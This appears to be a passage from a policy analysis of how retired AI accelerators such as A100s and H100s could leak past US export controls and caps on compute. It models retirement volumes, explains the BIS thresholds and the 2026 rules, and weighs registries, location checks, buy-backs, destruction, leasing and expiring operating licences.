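The chips retiring this year are the ones added L years ago, which amounted to A × G^−L. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the share of the stock that retires each year:

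share retired = G^−L × (1 − 1/G) / (1 − G^−L)

With no growth, G is 1 and the share is simply 1/L.

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, roughly 3% of the world's total, which implies a stock of about 22 million at the end of 2025. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million had been sold, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. It also finds that the stock tripled in 2025, with 2.7 times as much added as in 2024. The table applies several growth rates to the 22 million as an illustration, not a forecast.

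| Growth factor G | Years in service L | Share retired each year | H100-equivalents retired | If 10% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 (as in 2025) | 6 | 0.16% | 36,000 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.8% | 175,000 | 17,500 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3% | 710,000 | 71,000 |
| 1 (no growth) | 6 | 17% | 3.7 million | 370,000 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 14% | 3.1 million | 310,000 |

The first and fourth rows differ a hundredfold because of growth. When purchases nearly triple every year, the market of six years ago was tiny compared with today's. Zeoli makes the same point about the age of installed chips, 61% of which are no more than two years old at 50% growth, compared with 33% at zero growth.

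The seriousness of the resale leak also depends heavily on how long owners keep chips in service. If Burry were right that chips are finished after two or three years, the leak would be much more serious than the evidence about A100s suggests. The claim that accelerators quickly become worthless to their owners is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that resale is harmless, without an explanation of where the discarded chips go.

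The model assumes that every chip retires at the same age and that none break before then, so real retirements would be more spread out and somewhat smaller. It also counts only peak speed. For chips without 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI substitutes their 16-bit speed, which understates by half how useful a V100 is to someone who works in 16 bits.

### A rival at the frontier and a fixed cap

The assumed leak would do almost nothing to help a rival catch up. At 2025's growth rate, it comes to 3,600 H100-equivalents a year, as much computing power as Nvidia ships in Rubin chips in about four hours. OpenAI alone had around 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and had been roughly quadrupling its computing power every year.

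The leak will grow, however, because most of the chips that will retire in 2031 are already in data centres. If the 14.7 million H100-equivalents added in 2025 stay in service for six years, a 10% leak in 2031 will be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as OpenAI's entire supply at the end of 2025. Later purchases will change only how large that leak is relative to everyone else's chips.

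| Yearly growth in additions after 2025 | World stock at the end of 2031 | Leak in 2031 | Leak as a share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.85 billion | 1.5 million | 0.08% |
| 1.5-fold | 460 million | 1.5 million | 0.3% |
| None | 88 million | 1.5 million | 1.7% |

The last column matters for export controls meant to keep China behind, and its figures stay small as long as the industry keeps growing. Only the scenario in the bottom row is a real problem. A buyer who could run leaked chips for another four years would build up nearly 7% of the world's stock, more than the just over 5% that Epoch AI estimates Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

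For a fixed cap, the absolute number matters. With the earlier example limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be enough for 1,500 forbidden clusters. The leak would also grow steeply, because retirements in 2031 would be 2.7 times those in 2030. Better algorithms would meanwhile let each cluster train a better model.

A 10% leak may be too low an estimate for a compute cap, which would also have to keep chips from unlicensed groups in the seller's own city. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore proposes penalties for unauthorized resale and excessive stockpiling as well as illegal exports. Without such rules, someone trying to exceed the cap could buy nearly any used chip on the open market.

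Old A100s could make the cap harder to enforce because a buyer can get thousands of them from dozens of sellers, none of whom sees the total. Exceeding the cap would take far fewer new Rubin chips, but Nvidia knows who placed its large orders, and a regulator could require it to report them.

A restricted buyer could use the 9,600 A100s considered earlier to perform about 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, and inference is easier than training. Analysts at Alpine, quoted by Fortune (2025), argue that a larger number of older chips can often substitute for the latest ones in inference, and that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch.

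The closest study of this question is about gaming GPUs, which are weaker than data-centre accelerators and much easier to buy. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the think tank IAPS, simulated a Chinese effort to stockpile them until 2035. It found that a well-funded buyer could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions, enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to match the computing power the researchers expected GPT-5 to need. The stockpile would not be enough to keep up with the frontier, partly because the speed advantage of data-centre GPUs in training would grow from about threefold in 2025 to fivefold in 2035.

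Retired accelerators would probably follow the same pattern. They have more memory and faster links than gaming GPUs, so each is more useful for training, but buyers can't order more from a factory.

*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues that hardware export controls are leaky and that advances in machine learning let China do more with weaker chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise predicts that people who can't get the best chips will use larger quantities of weaker ones. This does happen, but Chinese buyers now pay five or six times the American price for B300s, which they would be unlikely to do if large numbers of older chips served them equally well.

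### Easier ways to get computing power

So far, China has obtained far more computing power through other routes. Smugglers took 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025, more than 130 times the 3,600 in the model's first row. The Insider reports that early in 2026 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. However, Nvidia shipped only limited numbers of its H200 and had stopped by 20 November, according to Kasanmascheff's *Nvidia B300 Chip Exporters Have to Find New Buyers*. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad with few restrictions until November. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) and attributes most of that to Chinese-made chips and overseas rental.

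These routes are not equally secure. Governments narrowed three of them in 2026, and the price of old A100 servers in China tripled over the same period. Used chips are therefore a reserve supply that matters more as controls on other sources improve. If smuggling fell tenfold, it would still supply far more compute than leaked used chips do now, but not more than the 1.5 million H100-equivalents of used chips that might leak in 2031.

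Chinese-made chips could make resale less important. IAPS expected even a large stockpile of gaming GPUs to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's output is limited and that its software trails Nvidia's, so for now Chinese firms have good reason to keep buying old Nvidia hardware.

### If powerful AI takes decades

People who worry about compute controls disagree about when AI will become dangerous enough for the controls to matter most. If it does by 2029, used chips will play a small part. If chips serve for six years, only those bought by 2023 will have retired by then. The growth figures above imply that the world had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A tenth of them is 190,000, less than half of what smugglers moved in 2025.

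Longer timelines give chips bought in 2025 and later time to reach the secondary market. They also make it more likely that hardware progress will slow down. Old chips would then be closer in performance to new ones, which would make them more useful to buyers but give their first owners less reason to replace them.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year and that hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year. Multiplying the two gives an annual growth factor of 2.2. The next table shows results for this growth factor, then for flat spending, and then for flat spending with hardware progress at half the rate.

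| Yearly hardware progress | Growth in spending | When owners replace chips | Years in service | New chip's advantage at retirement | Share of stock retired each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | Fixed age | 6 | 4.8-fold | 0.5% |
| 30% | None | Fixed age | 6 | 4.8-fold | 6% |
| 15% | None | Fixed age | 6 | 2.3-fold | 10% |
| 15% | None | When new chips are 4.8 times as good | 11.3 | 4.8-fold | 3.4% |

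If owners replace chips at a fixed age, slower chip progress makes the leak worse, because a larger share of the stock retires each year and each retired chip is less than half as far behind new ones. Replacement could happen at a fixed age if leases, warranties or the end of Nvidia's software support set the date.

If owners instead replace chips once new ones are better by a fixed factor, slower progress nearly halves yearly retirements. A retired chip is then just as far behind new chips as it would be with faster progress, but it is over eleven years old, so it is more likely to be broken or to lack current software.

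Owners in 2026 behaved more like the second group. They kept A100s past six years because the chips still earned money, so slower hardware progress by itself would probably reduce the leak. The end of rapid growth in spending has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. It raises yearly retirements from 0.5% of the stock to 6%, or to 3.4% if owners then keep their chips for eleven years. A slow future is therefore worse for compute controls mainly because the stock no longer grows so much before old chips retire.

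### If the market crashes

A crash could suddenly bring about that situation by reducing orders for new chips and prompting early sales of old ones. Owners other than the five hyperscalers held about 29% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, or 6.4 million H100-equivalents. If bankruptcies put a tenth of that up for sale, those 640,000 H100-equivalents would be about as much as all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and 18 times the yearly retirements in the model's first row.

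Kshirsagar compares a glut of accelerators to the used Tesla market after the company cut its new-car prices. He writes that used Teslas lost 25% to 30% of their value a year, until people who could never have afforded a new one could buy them. He uses the comparison to argue that resale won't support the values in the owners' accounts. The implication for compute controls is more worrying, because the buyers of cheap used chips would include those who can't legally buy new ones.

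The market had a small preview of a chip surplus in November 2026, when Washington restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Within days sellers were offering thousands of B300s, some apparently intended for data centres that would have served Chinese customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*. Asian data centres also tried to rent their spare capacity to American customers. The rent for a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. It was still far above the $4.55 of a year earlier.

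Demand elsewhere was so strong that the sellers could look for lawful buyers without cutting prices much. In a general crash, many of those buyers would be trying to sell too, although some owners would keep running their chips, as Goedecke expects. Restricted buyers would gain most if the crash hit American investors but left Chinese demand intact, because they could then outbid almost everyone for H100s and Blackwell chips with years of use left.

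## Rules for used accelerators and proposals to change them

American export rules treat used accelerators like new ones. They classify a chip by its performance, and the restrictions then depend on where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. An A100 that has run for six years is under the same restrictions as a new one, and remains so until it is destroyed or the government changes the control list.

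The rules mostly start at the border, though. A reseller in Minnesota can sell 9,600 A100s to a buyer in Texas without a licence.

### Which sales need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, allows any transaction that its regulations don't specifically restrict. Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, the seller of a used accelerator can break the law in four main ways:

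- **Export.** Shipping an A100 from the United States to China requires a licence.
- **Re-export.** So does shipping one from Germany to China, even if neither the buyer nor the seller is American.
- **Transfer (in-country).** This means a change of user or use inside one foreign country. A data centre in Shanghai that lawfully bought A100s in 2021 needs an American licence to sell them to a company across the street.
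- **Dealing in goods already exported illegally.** Nobody may knowingly buy, sell, store, use, finance or repair a smuggled chip.

The United States can do little to enforce the last two rules inside China. The Shenzhen repair shops described earlier work openly on chips, although the rules prohibit this work if the shops know the chips were smuggled. The rules have more effect on companies that need American suppliers, banks or customers.

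The ban on dealing in smuggled goods can also apply to a sale inside the United States. The Minnesota reseller would break the law by selling the chips to the Texan knowing that the Texan planned to ship them to China illegally. BIS extends the ban to people who only negotiate such a deal. "Knowledge" includes being aware that an illegal export is highly probable, and a seller can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. But after several honest sales, the person who sells to a smuggler may have no reason to suspect anything.

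BIS gives buyers more help with aircraft by publishing a list of individual planes involved in suspected violations. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) records that the agency removed eight Belarusian airliners from the list in September 2025. While they were listed, the agency's ban restricted their maintenance and repair. A similar list of serial numbers for smuggled servers would give brokers and repairers something to check. It would work less well than the aircraft list because a server can sit in a locked room for years, while a plane has to land at airports where people can read its registration.

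The lack of export controls on domestic sales matters most for a fixed cap on computing power, because an unlicensed group in Texas could buy all 9,600 A100s and run them there without violating export law.

### Where the V100 and the A100 fall

The American rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

Manufacturers already count each multiply-and-add as two operations, so TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second, excluding any speedup from skipping zeros, multiplied by the bit length. The V100 performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 125 × 16 = 2,000. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest result among them.

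The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by silicon area in square millimetres. This stops a manufacturer from getting around the TPP limit by selling many small, efficient chips. The current thresholds date from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets them out as follows.

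| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

A data-centre chip that fits any row needs a licence for China.

| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 × 16 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Outside both categories |
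| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |

The V100 is above the 1,600 line, so whether the rule covers it depends on its performance density, which appears to be low enough to exempt it because its silicon is so large. An American reseller can therefore send used V100s to most buyers in China without a licence under this rule. Other rules still restrict the buyer and the use, such as the bans on supplying military users and companies on the Entity List, a US blacklist. A Chinese company that builds a cluster like the one with 128 V100s described earlier is generally not evading US controls.

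The A100's TPP is only 4% above the 4,800 threshold, but a seller couldn't avoid the licence requirement by slowing the chip slightly. At a TPP of 4,790, its performance density would be 5.8, which would put it in category 3A090.b, and chips in that category also need a licence for China.

TPP is a theoretical peak, so wear doesn't lower it, and the thresholds are fixed, so no chip drops below them as it ages. BIS could raise the thresholds as the frontier advances, which would make sense if the only aim were to keep China behind, but this would free a whole generation of used chips from the controls at once. The 2023 rule did the opposite by bringing the A800 under control. The A800 had slower links than the A100 but the same arithmetic speed, and the rule stopped counting link speed, so A800s that arrived legally now need a licence to change hands.

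### A legal route to China since January 2026

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a US presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS had new chips in mind, such as Nvidia's H200, but the A100 and H100 are also well below both limits. The B200 exceeds both. The rule therefore opens a possible legal route to China for most of the Nvidia chips likely to retire before about 2030.

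The rule applies the same conditions to used chips as to new ones. An applicant must show that the export won't take factory capacity away from American customers, which a reseller can do easily because the chips already exist. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment, which would be a useful check on used goods anyway.

The limit on quantity is harder for a reseller to meet. The combined TPP of a product exported to China may not exceed half the combined TPP of that product received by customers in the United States. Nvidia knows how many A100s it has shipped to US customers, but a broker doesn't. If BIS let brokers count only their own sales, a broker would have to sell two A100s in the United States for each one it sent to China.

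The new policy covers only exports from the United States. A used H100 shipped from Minnesota to Shanghai gets case-by-case review, but one shipped from Frankfurt still faces a presumption of denial. So do transfers within China and sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that its guidance on these subsidiaries covers complete servers as well as bare chips, which matters for used A100s because they are often sold in servers.

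### The November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026 BIS published a broader interim rule, which took effect immediately while the agency collects comments. A detailed summary in National Law Review (2026) lists no provision aimed at used equipment, but two parts of the rule affect resale a good deal.

The first change is a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates has a similar requirement, with an exception for pre-approved companies.

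In the five countries, recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from the licence requirement if the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Singapore without a licence, but it needs one to sell the retired chips to a Singaporean broker. The rule makes resale harder than the original sale, and resale is where leakage from the controls would begin.

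The company could still sell 10,000 A100s to an American-owned broker in Singapore and report the deal. The report would list the parties, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, so BIS would know how many A100s had gone to the broker. But National Law Review's list of the report's contents doesn't include serial numbers, so investigators couldn't use the report to determine whether an A100 found in Shenzhen was one of the 10,000.

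The other change concerns rental. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know that the centre provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts this at 758 H100s or 334 B200s. Exceeding the limit would take 2,404 A100s, or about a quarter of the racks listed on eBay. V100s don't count towards the limit because they are outside the controlled categories.

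This limit can apply to chips installed years ago. If a data centre in Brazil starts renting its old A100s to Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The operator then needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that already provided such service have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

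A Malaysian operator with ageing A100s and mostly Chinese customers therefore has fewer choices than before. It needs a licence to keep serving those customers above the limit, and another licence to sell the chips to a Malaysian buyer. It can ship them to Germany without a licence, provided the buyer isn't Chinese-owned. Sellers also have to ask a foreign data centre how it screens its own customers, and must assume its screening is inadequate if it won't answer. Nvidia has the staff to make these checks, but a small broker may decide to sell only to Americans.

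The rental limit applies separately to each data centre or linked group of data centres, so a Chinese company could rent up to the limit at several unconnected sites. It also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips there have never been exported.

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it had asked Congress for a law giving it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed one. If a court struck down the rental limit, the licence requirements for selling the hardware would probably survive, because BIS's power over physical goods is much clearer.

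### Six proposals for the end of a chip's first life

None of these rules requires an owner to report what happens to an accelerator it retires. The proposals below would intervene at different points.

| Proposal | What it interrupts | Could it cover chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Untraceable sales | Yes, if owners register them |
| Location verification | Undetected moves to a forbidden country | Some |
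| Buy-back | Sales to outside buyers | Yes |
| Certified destruction | All resale | Yes |
| Leasing instead of selling | Resale by the user | No |
| Expiring operating licences | Use by a forbidden buyer | Very few |

The last two proposals would do little about the chips that matter most over the next few years. If every new accelerator needed an operating licence from 2028 and stayed in service for six years, the first of them would reach the secondary market in 2034. The many chips installed in 2025 would retire around 2031 and would not need a licence to operate.

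### A registry that follows each chip

A registry would record every accelerator's serial number and owner from the factory until its destruction. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests an international registry to which makers and resellers would report transfers. A registry would help investigators most with old chips, which are the hardest to trace, and it could show a regulator that one buyer was collecting A100s from many sellers.

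Existing chips wouldn't be very hard to include. The five hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI computing power, presumably already keep inventories. Small owners would be more likely to ignore the requirement, but governments already register cars, which cost about as much as a used H100.

Owners could lie, of course. A smuggler might report chips as scrapped or keep empty cases in the racks. Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip to catch this. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing and an inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

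1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of an owner's chips are missing, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the owner has 10,000 chips or a million. If 10% are missing, 29 checks give the same chance. This works only if the inspector chooses the serial numbers and the owner has no time to borrow replacements.

Companies can reasonably object to a registry on privacy grounds. Competitors can learn a lot about a company's plans from how many chips it owns and where it keeps them, and thieves or an enemy's military could use a leaked registry to pick targets. A regulator could keep the records confidential and leave out anyone who owns only a few chips. It should still record sales to those small owners, because otherwise a large buyer could buy through many of them.

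### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server in a known place sends the accelerator a random number, which the accelerator signs with a secret key and sends back. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a 5-millisecond round trip proves that the chip is within 750 km of the server. Real networks are slower, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would rule out mainland China, which is well over 1,000 km away.

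This method of locating chips fails if someone copies the secret key into a computer in Singapore and sends the accelerator to Shanghai. It therefore suits newer chips better. The H100 was Nvidia's first accelerator designed for confidential computing, a security system in which the chip proves its identity with a built-in key. An A100 could respond using software alone, but a skilled owner could fake its response much more easily. A chip that never connects to the internet can't be located either, although the lack of a response would at least give the regulator a reason to investigate.

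The Chip Security Act would make some kind of check compulsory. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the act becoming law. The mandate would apply to covered products that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

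That wording doesn't limit the requirement to new chips, so a used H100 would need a mechanism the next time it changed hands abroad. A chip that stayed with its foreign owner wouldn't need one, and neither would a chip sold inside the United States until somebody exported it. The bill requires a mechanism only where feasible techniques make one practicable, so Commerce could excuse older chips that can't run a reliable check.

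Commerce would also choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, written assurances from companies and location signals as options. Inspections at the first buyer's data centre would reveal that a chip had left, and location signals could help show where it went. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections and doesn't require surprise ones. Anyone who knew the inspection date could bring missing chips back for the day.

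The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, replied that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is plausible for current chips, since the basic technique is simple, but it is weaker evidence about the A100.

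In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman fears that tracking rules will push customers towards Chinese chips. In 1998 he voted to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But the American and Chinese governments were already restricting Nvidia's sales there, so Huawei's gains are weak evidence of how a customer in France would react to a location check. Although the risk is real for new chips, buyers of used A100s want a cheap chip that runs Nvidia's software, which Huawei doesn't make.

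The bill is close to becoming law. In November it was included in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker who had to approve the three measures agreed to include them in the final package. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed the annual defence bill every year for half a century. If the package passes this month, the one-year deadline would fall around the end of 2027, several years before the largest wave of retirements.

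### Buying chips back or destroying them

In a buy-back, the manufacturer or a government would buy retired accelerators before anyone else could, then destroy them or resell them to buyers it trusts. This needs no new technology and works on any chip whose owner is willing to sell.

A buy-back would be expensive because nobody knows in advance which chips would leak, so it would have to cover nearly all of them. Even at $2,000 per H100-equivalent, about a third of today's price for used 40 GB A100s, buying the 14.7 million H100-equivalents added in 2025 would cost $29 billion when they retire. Smugglers could still outbid the programme for the chips they wanted, because A100 servers sell for much more in China than in the United States.

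Under a cheaper version, the original sales contract would give Nvidia the right to match any outside offer. Nvidia would pay for chips only when it objected to the buyer. It already guarantees part of the resale value in some financing deals, so it has a reason to watch the used market. It would also have a reason to buy up old chips that compete with its new ones, and competition authorities might object. Chips already sold would be covered only if their owners agreed to new contracts.

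Certified destruction is even simpler. A licensed firm shreds each chip, which permanently removes it from the market, and sends its serial number to the regulator. A law could apply this to chips already in use, at least inside the country that passed it.

The certificate is reliable only if the firm is honest. In 2020 Apple sued GEEP, a Canadian recycler, alleging that about 100,000 devices sent for destruction had been resold. Many of the devices could be detected because they connected to mobile networks, an advantage that a chip regulator would lack. Witnesses or cameras at the shredder would help, and they would cost little compared with the chips.

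Compulsory destruction would mainly harm the people who would otherwise have used the chips. A university group can currently buy eight 40 GB A100s for about $15,000, plus the price of a server to put them in. The total is a small fraction of the price of a new B200 server. If the rule followed the existing thresholds, the group could no longer buy A100s and would be left with V100s. This would be particularly hard on researchers in poorer countries, who are less likely to have a large cloud budget. A regulator could instead send retired chips to approved universities, which would have to register them and return them after use.

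The environmental case for reuse is weaker, because running old accelerators in place of new ones usually increases emissions. Reuse still saves metals and avoids some waste, and it is much easier to defend for a chip that a university uses lightly than for a full rack in a commercial data centre.

### Leasing instead of selling

If customers only leased accelerators, they would have nothing to resell. Google already does much the same with its TPUs. A manufacturer could also lease out chips installed in other companies' buildings and collect them when the lease ended.

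Leasing lets the leasing company, rather than the user, decide where a chip goes next, so it helps only if that company behaves well. A leasing company that sold its returned H100s to the highest bidder would be no better than a hyperscaler that did the same. The contract would also be hard to enforce abroad. A front company set up to smuggle chips could stop paying and disappear with them, as it can now.

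Financing is a more immediate obstacle. The leasing company would have to pay for the chips and bear the risk that they lose value, and Nvidia has been arranging for banks and investors to take on much of that cost and risk. Lenders like chips as collateral because they can sell them if the borrower defaults. A lease that banned resale to unapproved buyers would make the chips less valuable to a lender, but the lender could still sell them to other approved companies.

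Leasing saves a small research group money only if the group needs a chip for a short time. At the lowest A100 rent of $1.02 an hour, 78 days of continuous use costs as much as a used 40 GB card. The buyer also has to pay for a server and electricity, but someone who trains models all year would pay much more if they could only rent.

### Operating licences that expire

An accelerator could be designed to run at full speed only with a current digital licence. The manufacturer or regulator would sign a new licence every six months, say, and the chip would check the signature before starting work. After a resale, the new owner would have to apply in its own name. A prohibited buyer would get a chip that worked for a few months and then became very slow.

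This is the only one of the six proposals that still works after a chip has been smuggled. It needs no internet connection, since an owner can load a licence file by hand. But it requires a lock that the owner can't remove, and chips already on the market weren't designed with one. Nvidia could add a check to its software for existing chips, but a banned buyer would keep using the old version or write a replacement.

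Critics would call the lock a kill switch, with some justification. Anyone who stole the signing key could create unlimited licences, and anyone who blocked renewals could shut down lawful users such as hospitals as well as smugglers. Foreign governments would worry that Washington might block renewals. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in the H20; Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Designers could reduce the danger by requiring several independent parties to sign each licence, and by making a chip whose licence has expired slow down gradually instead of stopping.

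A manufacturer that controlled the licences could use them to sell more chips. Nvidia, for example, could make a chip unusable when it stopped supporting it in new software, and then sell the owner a new one. A fair scheme would require the issuer to renew licences for as long as an approved owner wanted to run the chip, and would say who takes over if the issuer goes bankrupt.

### Used chipmaking tools

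The United States has already applied export controls to chipmaking tools, which have a busy second-hand trade. Chinese factories regularly bought used tools from South Korea, Japan and Taiwan when the US restricted exports to China in October 2022. In March 2024 the Financial Times reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had stopped selling their used machines and were storing them in warehouses because they feared breaking American rules.

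Those companies were cautious without a buy-back or a registry because they depended on American technology and had far more to lose than an old machine was worth. The penalties are also large. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, agreed to pay $252 million for shipping $126 million of equipment to China through South Korea without a licence. BIS described the penalty as the legal maximum, twice the value of the equipment. The hyperscalers own most of the world's supply of accelerators and would probably be as cautious as Samsung with the ones they retire.

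Brokers and bankrupt neoclouds have less to lose than Samsung and SK Hynix, and accelerators are much easier to move than chipmaking tools. A chipmaking tool can weigh many tonnes and needs regular parts and service from its maker, so the maker usually knows where it is and can refuse to help a forbidden owner. An A100 module fits in a suitcase, and a dozen shops in Shenzhen can repair one. Samsung and SK Hynix could still sell their stored machines if the rules changed. An accelerator loses its value much faster than a chipmaking tool, so an owner who isn't sure what the law allows has more reason to sell quickly than to wait.
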